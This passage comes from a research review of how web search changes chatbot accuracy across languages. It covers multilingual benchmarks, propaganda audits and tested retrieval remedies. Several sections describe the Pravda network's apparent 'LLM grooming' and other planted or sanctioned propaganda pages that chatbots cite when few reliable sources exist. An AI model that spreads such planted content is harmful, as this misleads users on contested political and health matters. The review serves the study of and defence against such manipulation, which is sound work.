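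On the Hindi questions, GPT-5 lost only 15 points. Subtracting these losses from its scores with search gives about 58% without search in English and 60% in Hindi. GPT-5 was therefore about equally good in the two languages without search, but search helped it twice as much in English. If the Hindi questions had been harder in themselves, or if GPT-5 had understood Hindi poorly, its score without search should have been lower in Hindi too. The comparison isn't perfect, since the wrong options may have been easier to rule out in one language.

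Search clearly helped on average, even in Hindi. The study reports only the net change, so it doesn't show how many right answers became wrong with search.

Grok's citations also suggest a problem with search. Grok cited BBC News about 8 or 9 times a day in each of the other five languages but about twice a day in Hindi. It could evidently open BBC pages, so it seems to have had more trouble finding the Hindi ones. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search engines index fewer pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, or handle different spellings of Hindi names badly. They did not test either explanation.

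### What went wrong in 1,497 answers

Three language models sorted all the errors into eight types. The largest groups were:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search returned nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| The model used a related source that gave different details | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
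| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |

The first two types add up to 71.5%, and the researchers conclude that finding the right source is the main difficulty. The shares are approximate, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The search engine is not responsible for all of these failures, since the chatbot's model also writes the queries and chooses among the results.

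Overriding the evidence was a minor cause of error, which fits the controlled experiments in which models usually followed the text they were given. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, for which overriding accounted for 21.2% of errors, compared with less than 10% for every other model.

Related sources with different details caused about the same share of errors in Hindi (38.5%) as in French (39.5%), but Hindi had far more errors. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives about 8% of all Hindi answers and 4% of French ones with this type of error.

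### Indian mariners, and when a different answer is a wrong one

One Hindi question from February 9 was what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime sources give 10% to 12%. GPT-5 answered 10%, citing the site Sagar Sandesh.

According to Suzgun and colleagues, the error begins when the search tool returns English pages on the subject of a Hindi question. One of these pages contains a percentage of the kind the question asks for, and the model reports it accurately. The answer is then marked wrong because the article the question was based on gives a different figure.

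But the English figure may not be false. The researchers note that it has a different scope and date, and the question didn't mention the BBC article. Either number might be a good answer for someone who asked out of curiosity.

The same problem occurs in other languages. An English question asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*. The figure in the BBC article was about six million. Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season, chose five million and was marked wrong. A French question asked about the size of a land grant that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a formerly enslaved woman, administered in Florida from 1813. Grok found the 5-acre grant in the BBC article and a later one of 350 acres, and chose the larger.

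Nobody has counted how many of the 490 errors of this type were false answers and how many were defensible. The study therefore measures how often chatbots reproduce a particular article's details, and only indirectly how often they mislead.

English sources alone do not explain the Hindi gap either. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations. It was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, which the models answered nearly as well as English ones. English sources probably do more harm when the story is local and English coverage is thin. The citation counts are incomplete because the two Gemini models returned redirect links that hide the cited page.

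### How far the BBC results carry over to users

The multiple-choice format inflates the scores. On April 6, the team gave the models one day's questions with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70% to 71% without them, though the models ranked in the same order. The format may also hide differences between languages. GPT-5 lost 32 points in Arabic without the options, although that figure comes from only 25 questions. Accuracy in Arabic may therefore be less close to accuracy in English in ordinary use than in the multiple-choice test.

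All the queries came from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so the same Hindi question might return more Hindi pages in Delhi. BBC Hindi also published more stories about local events, transport and education, and the models did worse on these topics in every language. Comparing only education questions across languages reduced the Hindi gap but did not remove it.

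Basing the test on BBC articles makes it easier than using a small local newspaper would, because the articles are prominent on the web and other outlets often report the same facts. But the BBC also restricts AI companies' crawlers, which makes the test harder. Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of answers, so these models usually had to find the fact elsewhere.

The questions also contained no mistakes, unlike many that people ask. In a smaller English test, the researchers changed one fact in each question. For example, one question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. after his supposed death at 84, when it was his father who had died. Four models' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, with GPT-5 the lowest and Grok 4 the highest. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The test used only 100 deliberately misleading questions per model, so it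 gives little indication of how often users run into the problem.

### Do false pages fill the gaps?

Most of the pages behind the errors in the BBC study were probably written in good faith. A more serious possibility is that false pages rank higher in languages or on topics with few reliable pages, a gap researchers call a data void. In the break-even rule, a data void would make good passages rarer (a lower r), and persuasive false pages would displace correct memories more often (a lower s).

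The most cited comparison by language comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. For NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025), analysts asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Perplexity, about false stories in the news. The Social Science Research Council lists the failure rates:

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
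| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

NewsGuard attributes the high Russian and Chinese failure rates to lower-quality sources and state-controlled narratives in those languages, which may be right. A general shortage of web pages can't explain how the languages ranked, since English has the most text and did worse than Italian and French. For Russian and Chinese, state control of the press is a more plausible cause than a lack of text. The audit also counted refusals to answer as failures, so the rates don't show how often the chatbots repeated something false.

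In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard found that the language of a question can change which unreliable outlets a chatbot cites. Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, appeared nine times in answers to Mandarin prompts, while no Sputnik site appeared in the English answers. DeepSeek cited one of these Chinese-language sites for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed a petition to impeach the president. However, when asked the same question, Microsoft's Copilot cited an English-language site reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

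An audit in five European languages found little difference between them. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source tied to the Russian state. Spanish and Italian each had 12 such answers out of 60, and French and German each had 9, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

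The wording of the question mattered more. Neutral questions led to such citations 11% of the time, leading questions 18%, and requests for evidence to support a pro-Russian claim 24%. The rate also varied by topic, and nearly a quarter of the questions about Ukrainian conscription produced a Russian state source. Unlike the BBC study, this one used internet connections that appeared to come from countries where the languages are spoken. It counted citations, though, and an answer can cite a Russian state outlet to reject its claim.

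Researchers have also tested smaller languages, but with few questions. Four Nordic fact-checking organizations, working together as EDMO NORDIS, tested chatbots with 12 prompts in Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, including one about a Russian claim that a Danish fighter pilot had died. The chatbots repeated propaganda in some cases, but 12 prompts are too few to establish whether they do so more often in these languages than in English.

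Differences between languages can also come from the company that runs the chatbot. Euronews (2026) describes an audit by the research group Policy Genome, which asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer in English. In Russian, according to the group's founder, Ihor Samokhodskyi, it answered that the Bucha massacre was staged. Poor search ranking would not make a chatbot refuse to answer in one language, so Yandex's own rules are a likelier explanation for at least part of this difference. Samokhodskyi states in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the audit was not meant to establish causes.

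### The Pravda network: planted pages or missing ones?

The sharpest disagreement concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers. This tactic, now called "LLM grooming", could change what a model learns from its training data or put false pages where a chatbot will find them when it searches. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

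Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that figure. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, chose obscure ones that could slip past safety filters, and counted some answers that had identified the claim as disinformation. In their own test, in April 2025, they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

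The kind of prompt that led to a Pravda citation is the main evidence for data voids:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 closely matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The network's sites appeared when a question contained details that no mainstream outlet had covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had succeeded in influencing chatbots generally, its sites would have appeared for all kinds of prompts. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which suggests that the search tool also matters.

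This is good evidence that reliable coverage keeps Pravda pages out of answers, but weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because anyone trying to reach chatbots would choose topics that nobody else covers. A search tool given the precise details of a Pravda story should rank that story highly whether or not anyone wrote it for chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. A Lawfare article likewise argues that some false stories enter search results by spreading widely through fringe outlets, while others are direct attempts to corrupt AI systems.

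A study by Demos, a British think tank, offers more direct evidence of intent. It concerns the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it, and both the EU and the United States have imposed sanctions on it. As Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and used them to write prompts in English, French and German for five models. The results were:

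- 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way.
- 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source.
- 16.6% served the propaganda, either by endorsing it or by treating it as a legitimate side of a debate.

GPT-4.1 mini, for example, cited the foundation as evidence for a story about human meat in Ukrainian food warehouses. A member of the Demos team said that the foundation's pages contain hundreds of small technical details that make them more visible to AI systems, which would mean that someone designed the pages to be found. But the study does not compare them with similar pages that lack those details, so it can't show how much the design helped. A data void could also have contributed, because the claims were so bizarre that few reliable outlets would have covered them.

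The 16.6% is not directly comparable with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, because their 5% includes only answers that supported a false claim. Adding the roughly ten answers that presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports" raises their figure to between 7% and 8%. The models differed as well. According to Nilsson-Julien, OpenAI said its model in the study had been available only to developers and had since been retired. Mistral said the study used raw models, while its finished product has built-in reasoning and context scanning.

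The evidence suggests that chatbots rarely cite Pravda sites in normal use. In *Talking points*, only two links in the 300 answers led to Pravda sites, although all the questions were about the war. But the network's pages can also reach a chatbot indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counts 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A chatbot that cites one of those pages would appear to be relying on Wikipedia. The count doesn't show how many of the pages repeat a false claim or how often a search tool returns them.

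This evidence suggests that planted pages and missing sources work together. Someone has to publish the false page, and the chatbot retrieves it mainly when little else matches the question. The studies disagree about how much deliberate design adds to this effect, and none of them has measured it.

### Checking social media claims in five languages

Propaganda audits use questions chosen to provoke failure, whereas *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) used claims that were already circulating on X. Volunteers there write corrective notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note only after users with different viewpoints have rated it helpful. GPT-5.5 extracted 15,992 true and false claims from notes written in 2025. The claims are about politics and finance, in English, French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish.

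Models had to label each claim true or false. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims. The table shows the political claims, about 500 per language. Each cell gives the score without search, in whichever mode did better overall, followed by the score with search.

| Language | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
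| English | 55.5 → 81.2 | 65.7 → 82.4 | 67.7 → 86.1 |
| Japanese | 57.5 → 79.2 | 74.2 → 82.3 | 77.1 → 88.5 |
| Portuguese | 55.4 → 76.2 | 66.1 → 76.6 | 73.2 → 83.0 |
| Spanish | 50.9 → 74.8 | 67.2 → 78.1 | 66.8 → 80.2 |
| French | 51.6 → 73.3 | 67.5 → 75.6 | 70.7 → 82.5 |

Search helped all three models in every language, and each gained the most in English. In the BBC study, search also helped more in English than in Hindi. On the smaller set of financial claims, however, all three models gained the most in Japanese. The claims also differ between languages, so some of the variation reflects differences in difficulty.

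These results do not show what happens in a data void, because each claim comes from a post that people had already corrected with evidence, and all five languages have plenty of web text. The note itself may also be on the web by the time the model searches. When the researchers independently checked a sample of the labels, they disagreed with about 10% of them.

Singh and colleagues also compared the websites the models cited with those in the volunteers' notes. The overlap score was 0.62 for Grok, 0.13 for GPT-5-nano and 0.04 for Gemini. When they gave the models the notes' links as a starting point, overlap rose to 0.94 for Grok and 0.56 for GPT-5-nano, and their overall scores rose by 2.0 and 1.5 points. Gemini's overlap stayed near zero and its score did not change significantly.

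The researchers conclude that models do better when they use the sources people trust. The comparison within each model supports this, but Gemini scored higher than GPT-5-nano with ordinary search despite its lower overlap with those sources. Many of Gemini's recorded sources were Google search pages, which may have hidden the sites it actually used.

### A warning from Telugu

None of these audits covers a language with much less web text than Hindi. A laboratory test in Telugu, a language of southern India, gives some idea of how poor search could affect chatbots in such languages. Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, asked open models to judge 5,006 claims about Indian news. The scores are again F1, out of 100.

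| Model and language | No passages | Search | Search with reranking and other additions | Pages known to be relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, English | 80.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, Telugu | 43.0 | 40.8 | 44.3 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 75.1 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Telugu | 70.7 | 38.9 | 41.8 | 80.6 |

In Telugu, search hurt the model that did better without it more, as the break-even rule predicts. Llama 3.3 lost 32 points, while Llama 3, which did badly without search, lost only 2. Reranking and the other additions recovered little of the loss, probably because the right pages were rarely among the candidates.

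The search system was unusually weak. It relied partly on a small language model to supply documents, and it did badly in English too, so the losses don't measure a penalty for Telugu. The known pages may have made the task too easy, because nearly all the false claims came from fact-checking websites, and those sites' pages may state the verdict. The pages were in English even for the Telugu claims, which shows that the models could use English evidence to judge them.

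### Health claims and misleading medical answers

The largest multilingual study of health questions did not involve search. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, used GPT-4o mini to translate 1,975 nutrition and health claims that regulators in the EU and Britain had authorized. They then asked seven models, in 21 languages, whether the evidence supported each claim. Average accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. It tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like English.

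Every claim in this part of the study was true, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The lower Persian score could therefore reflect greater caution as well as less knowledge. The study also can't show whether search would narrow the gap. It does suggest that chatbots may be less accurate in some languages before they retrieve any pages, which leaves more errors for good search to correct.

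Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, tested real search products, though only in English. They ran 178 health queries through Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Thirteen of the queries named a medical condition whose existence doctors dispute, and both products mentioned the dispute every time. But when the query instead asked for the condition's symptoms, which assumes that it exists, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of its answers and Perplexity in 69%.

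The wording of a question also affected which pages the answers cited. The researchers asked why each of 28 medical procedures is safe and why it is dangerous, as in "Why is hysterectomy dangerous". They measured overlap by dividing the number of pages cited in both answers by the number cited in either. The overlap averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. When both answers cited the same page, they drew on different parts of it.

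Answers about surgical complications were often accurate but incomplete. Google's answers included how common the complications are in only 4% of cases, and Perplexity's in 5%. Such an answer can have 100% factual precision and still frighten a patient away from a safe operation. The necessary facts were often in the sources the products cited, so missing or false pages do not explain the omissions.

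### Which of these studies measured ranking?

No study in this section recorded the order in which a chatbot's search tool ranked reliable and false pages. The BBC study, *CommunityFact*, *Talking points* and the Pravda test recorded which sites the chatbots cited. NewsGuard's seven-language audit recorded how often answers failed. Wong and colleagues recorded how the cited pages changed with the wording of the query, and Garg and Fetzer used no search.

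Citations are a poor measure of how search results were ranked. A chatbot may ignore a false page ranked first, or cite one ranked ninth because it closely matches the question. If chatbots cite more false pages in one language, the search results in that language may be worse, or the model may be worse at rejecting false pages.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) comes closest to measuring ranking. Working with NewsGuard, NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page of results gave false information, and a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all. The chatbots failed less often, which suggests that they can sometimes challenge a false story even when search results are bad. However, their own search tools may also have returned better pages than the public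 search engines did.

To find out whether false pages rank higher where reliable ones are scarce, researchers would need to ask the same questions in several languages, save the full list of results behind each answer, and have people who read the language judge every page. They would also need to count the reliable pages on the subject in each language. Only the companies that run the chatbots can see all of the result lists.

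## Tested ways to keep the benefit and reduce the harm

Researchers have tested several remedies. Better search or ranking makes a good passage more likely to reach the model (a higher r in the break-even rule), and translating a passage can help the model use it (a higher g). A system can also skip the search when the model's memory is the better source.

| Where it acts | Remedy | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
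| Before the search | Skip the search for well-known subjects or facts | Wikipedia |
| Search | Search more, or add the model's reasoning to the query | A fixed collection of web documents |
| Search | Train the model to search one group of languages after another | Wikipedia |
| Ranking | Train the reranker on passages that led to good answers | Wikipedia |
| Selection | Have a model judge each passage | Saved Google results, Wikipedia and prepared sets of passages |
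| Reading | Translate the passages, with or without quality scores | Wikipedia |

None of these trials used live web search. Nearly all report only average scores, so a gain could come from correcting more wrong answers, overturning fewer right ones, or both.

### Deciding whether to search

*When Not to Trust Language Models* tests a popularity cut-off above which the system skips retrieval. For each relation in PopQA, the researchers chose the cut-off, measured in page views, that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions.

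The best version raised GPT-3's accuracy to 46.5%, which is 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Rather than simply falling back on memory, this version combined Contriever with GenRead, a technique in which the model writes its own background passage before answering. GenRead also helped GPT-3 when used alone, so the cut-off may not account for the whole gain.

Based on the earlier counts for GPT-3 with Contriever, a system that always chose correctly between retrieval and memory would raise accuracy from 41% to 51% by keeping the right answers that retrieval overturned. The model got the remaining 49% of questions wrong both with and without retrieval, so no rule about when to search could fix them.

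The cut-off also halved the cost of running GPT-3 on PopQA. On EntityQuestions, where few subjects are popular, it saved 15% and was about as accurate as constant retrieval. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little because they still needed retrieval for almost every question.

Maekawa and colleagues chose between memory and retrieval using their counts of subjects and of subject-relation pairs instead of page views. On WiTQA, accuracy from memory rose steadily with both counts but not with page views, so the counts are probably a better guide to when a model can answer correctly from memory. This method improved results by up to 10.1%. The paper also reports a figure of 8.1%, but doesn't make clear whether the two figures refer to two models or to two baselines. A real system would first have to identify the subject and relation in the user's question, which is difficult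 when a question involves several steps.

Both rules fail on new facts about famous subjects. When a famous football club replaces its manager, its page views rise, so the system becomes more likely to skip the search just as the model's remembered answer goes out of date. Counting how often the club appears with the word "manager" doesn't help, because many older texts name the previous managers. Popularity indicates how well a model could have learned a fact, but not whether the fact is still true. This problem rarely shows up on PopQA, because most of its relations, such as father and birthplace, don't change. A system could always search for facts that do change, such as who holds an office, but neither paper tests such a rule.

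Later methods, including the one in *Retrieval as a Decision*, have the model start a short draft and use it to decide whether to retrieve. The model's uncertainty about its draft should be a better guide than the entity's popularity when the model knows an obscure fact. But a model can be confident in an outdated answer, which may be why GPT-5-mini skipped some searches in Kale's test of facts that had changed.

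### Searching more and writing fuller queries

If the first search misses the evidence, the model can search again. Lu and colleagues tested this on Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus by varying GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort, which also affects how often the model searches.

| Effort | English evidence: accuracy | Evidence found | Searches | Translated evidence: accuracy | Evidence found | Searches |
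|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15.2% | 18.2% | 2.1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Medium | 32.9% | 42.9% | 13.2 | 11.9% | 24.0% | 14.2 |
| High | 36.0% | 52.5% | 26.3 | 15.2% | 33.4% | 28.7 |

At high effort, the agent answered 15.2% of the questions correctly with translated evidence. It reached the same accuracy with English evidence at low effort, using about one-fourteenth as many searches. With translated evidence, going from low to medium effort added 7 percentage points for 12 extra searches per question, but going from medium to high added only 3 points for more than 14 extra searches.

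Of the two runs that reached 15.2%, one found 33.4% of the translated documents and the other found 18.2% of the English ones. The agent may have used the translated documents less well, or the low-effort run may have mostly answered easy questions for which one or two documents were enough.

Every question in this test has an answer, so the test can't measure whether more searching also made the agent worse at abstaining, as happened with o4-mini in *Over-Searching*.

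Fuller queries helped agents find more without extra searches. Before each search, an agent typically writes some reasoning about what it has found and what is missing, but the retriever receives only a short query. Lu and colleagues added the reasoning to the query without retraining the retriever. At medium effort, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 14.6% with translated evidence and from 32.9% to 36.1% with English evidence, while the number of searches fell slightly in both cases. Raising the effort to high instead produced about the same gain but required twice as many searches.

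The improvement with translated evidence was about 22 more right answers out of 830 in a single run, so some of it may be due to chance. Accuracy also rose by 2 points when the researchers spread the evidence across 12 languages, which makes a real effect more likely. The test used a dense retriever, which can compare a whole paragraph with each document. A web search engine designed for short queries might benefit less.

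### Training a model to search in several languages

A model can also learn when to continue searching. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to search Wikipedia in a set order of languages. The first search covers the language of the question, the second covers all the other languages, and any later search covers English. The model decides whether to search again and what to search for.

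During training, the model answers the same question in several languages. Each answer gets a reward based on the three-character score used in the ranking experiments. The training method compares each reward with the group average and makes the choices that led to above-average answers more likely. A weak answer in Finnish is therefore penalized if the model did well on the same question in English.

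The researchers found that training became unstable as they added languages, so they penalized wrong answers that resembled one another. For each wrong answer, the formula takes its similarity to the closest other wrong answer, subtracts 0.5 and multiplies the result by the number of wrong answers divided by five, up to a maximum of one. If a group contains two wrong answers with a similarity of 0.9, the penalty is 0.4 × 2/5, or 0.16, before a final scaling. The total reward can't fall below zero, so the penalty affects only wrong answers that earned partial credit.

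According to the paper, the trained models also did well in languages they were not trained on (Bengali and Telugu on one dataset). But none of the languages tested has as little web text as Yoruba. The fixed order may work poorly for languages with so little text, because the earlier results for Khmer and Yoruba suggest that a first search limited to the user's language would usually fail.

### Training a reranker on passages that led to good answers

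LAURA, the reranker by Wang and colleagues, is meant to counter rerankers' preference for English and the question's own language. Most rerankers learn from examples that people have labeled as relevant, and few such labels exist outside English. LAURA's training labels instead come from testing whether models answer well after reading a passage:

1. For each training question, BGE-M3 fetches 100 passages from Wikipedia in several languages.
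2. The existing reranker sorts the passages separately within each language and keeps up to five from each, so one language can't crowd out the others.
3. Several models answer from these groups of passages, and the groups that lead to the best answers go forward.
4. Four models answer from each remaining passage on its own. A passage counts as good if their average score is above 0.8 out of 1.
5. The reranker then trains on sets that contain one good passage and one or more others, and learns to give the good one the highest score.

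The error that training reduces in the last step is:

**loss = log(sum of exp(score) over all passages in the set) − score of the good passage**

When a good passage and a bad passage get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the good passage scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13.

The method produced about 18,000 training questions, averaging between six and seven good passages each. The table shows three-character scores on separate test questions, averaged over two rerankers and two answering models.

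| Question language | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 63.1 | 65.9 | +2.8 |
| Finnish | 55.1 | 57.8 | +2.7 |
| French | 59.8 | 62.3 | +2.5 |
| Spanish | 62.3 | 64.8 | +2.5 |
| Italian | 61.1 | 63.5 | +2.4 |
| German | 60.3 | 62.1 | +1.8 |
| Arabic | 31.7 | 32.9 | +1.2 |
| English | 66.6 | 67.8 | +1.2 |
| Russian | 46.8 | 47.5 | +0.7 |
| Thai | 24.2 | 24.9 | +0.7 |
| Japanese | 28.1 | 28.6 | +0.5 |
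| Chinese | 25.3 | 25.8 | +0.5 |
| Korean | 25.0 | 24.8 | −0.2 |

The average rose by 1.5 points, about a tenth of the gap between ordinary ranking and oracle selection. The changes for Japanese, Chinese and Korean were not statistically significant. The paper states that its conclusions hold after correcting for testing many languages, but with 13 languages the usual correction requires a p-value below about 0.004. Russian (0.046) and Thai (0.012) are above that threshold, which leaves eight languages with reliable gains.

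The six largest gains were all in European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and the lowest-scoring languages gained little. The scoring method may be partly responsible. A name copied from a German passage can also be correct in Portuguese, but a Korean answer earns no points unless the name is written in Korean script. The same scores determined which passages counted as good in training, so LAURA may have had fewer useful examples for languages in other scripts.

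Training also did not check whether the models could answer without the passage. If all four could, an irrelevant passage could count as good. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* subtracts each model's score without the passage from its score with it, which would remove most such cases.

The choice of training passages still mattered. Training the BGE reranker on its own top results did not improve it, and neither did training it on a general multilingual dataset of similar size. Labeling the passages requires generating many model answers, but once trained, LAURA takes no more compute to run than the reranker it replaces.

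### Judging passages before use

A system can also ask a language model to check each passage before the answering model sees it. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested how much checking is worthwhile in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In the basic method, a model rates each passage from 0 to 5 for relevance to the question, and the highest-rated passages go into the prompt. Other versions use more model calls, either to repeat the rating three times or to add judges that look for inconsistencies and conflicts between passages.

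The team tested five open models on three sets of English questions. The first set uses Google results saved by other researchers, including dates where available. The second mixes misinformation, irrelevant text and passages about different people or things with the same name. The third uses Wikipedia. When the models had room for five passages, rating each passage once for relevance raised average accuracy by 3.3 points on the Google results, 1.0 on the mixed passages and 2.7 on Wikipedia. Repeating the ratings or adding judges brought no reliable further gain.

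Rating the passages helped less when more of them fit in the prompt. On the Google results, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 11.4 points with room for three passages, 6.8 with room for five and 2.1 with room for ten. With room for ten, almost every passage fits, so the ratings can change only the order. For a model that can read many passages, supplying more of them may work as well as rating them. Mistral-7B scored 63.7% with three rated passages and 65.8% with five unrated ones.

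Rating ten passages takes ten extra model calls per question, and rating each one three times takes 30. An ordinary reranker may work as well with less computation. With Mistral-7B and five passages, the BGE reranker reached 67.9% on the Google results and 36.2% on the Wikipedia questions, compared with 63.7% and 33.8% for relevance ratings by the language model.

The hardest test used passages written to support a plausible wrong answer. Lee and colleagues took 500 TriviaQA questions, each with up to five passages of real evidence, and added either five of these misleading passages or five passages from unrelated questions. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy.

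| Check before answering | Unrelated passages added | False passages added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 41.6% |
| One relevance rating | 78.2% | 47.8% |
| One quality rating | 77.2% | 51.4% |
| Three quality ratings | 76.8% | 51.0% |

Checking improved accuracy by 6 to 10 points when the added passages were false, but the model was still 26 to 30 points less accurate than with unrelated passages, about the same gap as without checking. A relevance rating can't do much about a false passage that directly addresses the question, because the passage is relevant. General quality ratings did somewhat better, but a judge that lacks the answer may be unable to distinguish a true passage from a false one when both are well written. In the health experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, a reranker also failed to filter out adversarial documents.

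Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and a stronger judge might identify more of the false claims. The test also didn't include a run without passages, so it doesn't show whether the model would have done better from memory.

### Translating the passages

A good passage may still help little if it is in a language the model reads badly. Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2026), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*, propose CrossRAG, which searches Wikipedia in many languages, translates the top five passages into English and has the model answer in the user's language. They compared it with three other systems on three multilingual datasets, using GPT-4o, Command-R and Llama 3 8B. One searched only in the user's language, one translated the question and searched only in English, and one searched in many languages but left the passages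 untranslated.

Widening the search helped more than translating the passages, especially in low-resource languages. The table shows the average gain in points from each step.

| Model | Wider search: high-resource | Wider search: low-resource | Translation: high-resource | Translation: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Command-R | 4.4 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

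The advantage of translation for low-resource languages is less certain than these averages suggest. With GPT-4o, low-resource languages gained 7.1 points on one dataset but only 1.8 on MKQA, where high-resource languages gained 4.2. Judging by another table in the paper, Llama's gains in low-resource languages were one point smaller on two of the datasets.

On MKQA, GPT-4o scored 46.5% with only the question translated and 60.4% with translated passages. Translating only the question limited the system to English Wikipedia, so it missed any answer that existed only in another language.

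Translation also led models to answer in the right language more often and made the order of the passages less important. Its main drawback is having to translate five passages for every question. The quality of the translation also matters, since replacing Google Translate with GPT-4o raised scores by another 1.3 to 3.5 points.

Weaker translation can introduce errors, and rewriting the translated text can make them worse. Moon, Kim and Verma (2025), in *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system*, describe a Korean question about when a person named Gwisil Boksin died. The search returned a passage about Rumer Godden, who died on November 8, 1998. An earlier system, DKM-RAG, had a language model rewrite the translated passage to fit the question, and the rewritten version said Gwisil Boksin died on that date. The answering model then repeated the error. The researchers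 checked 1,855 rewritten passages and found that 214 of them (11.5%) contained names, places or dates that came from the question and were missing from the original passage.

QTT-RAG adds quality ratings to translated passages without changing their text. A small model translates passages into the user's language, and Llama 3.1 8B rates each translation from 0 to 5 for meaning, grammar and fluency. The answering model receives these ratings and an instruction to rely first on passages originally written in the user's language, then on the best translations. The table gives three-character scores averaged over six open models.

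| Passages supplied | Korean (XOR-TyDi) | Korean (MKQA) | Finnish (XOR-TyDi) | Chinese (MKQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated | 37.4 | 31.0 | 55.6 | 25.2 |
| Translated into the user's language | 38.5 | 31.1 | 56.1 | 29.7 |
| Translated and rewritten | 35.9 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 29.0 |
| Translated, with poor translations removed | 39.3 | 32.5 | 59.4 | 29.8 |
| Translated, with quality ratings | 40.8 | 36.6 | 58.4 | 30.0 |

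Quality ratings helped most in Korean. In Finnish, removing the poor translations worked slightly better, mainly because of one model, Aya-Expanse-8B. It scored 61.0 with that method but 55.4 with ratings, which was below its 57.6 with untranslated passages. In Chinese, the ratings added almost nothing to plain translation, as expected, since only 5% of the passages needed translating. Korean and Finnish, which Moon and colleagues call low-resource, have far more web text than Swahili or Yoruba, and probably better translation too.

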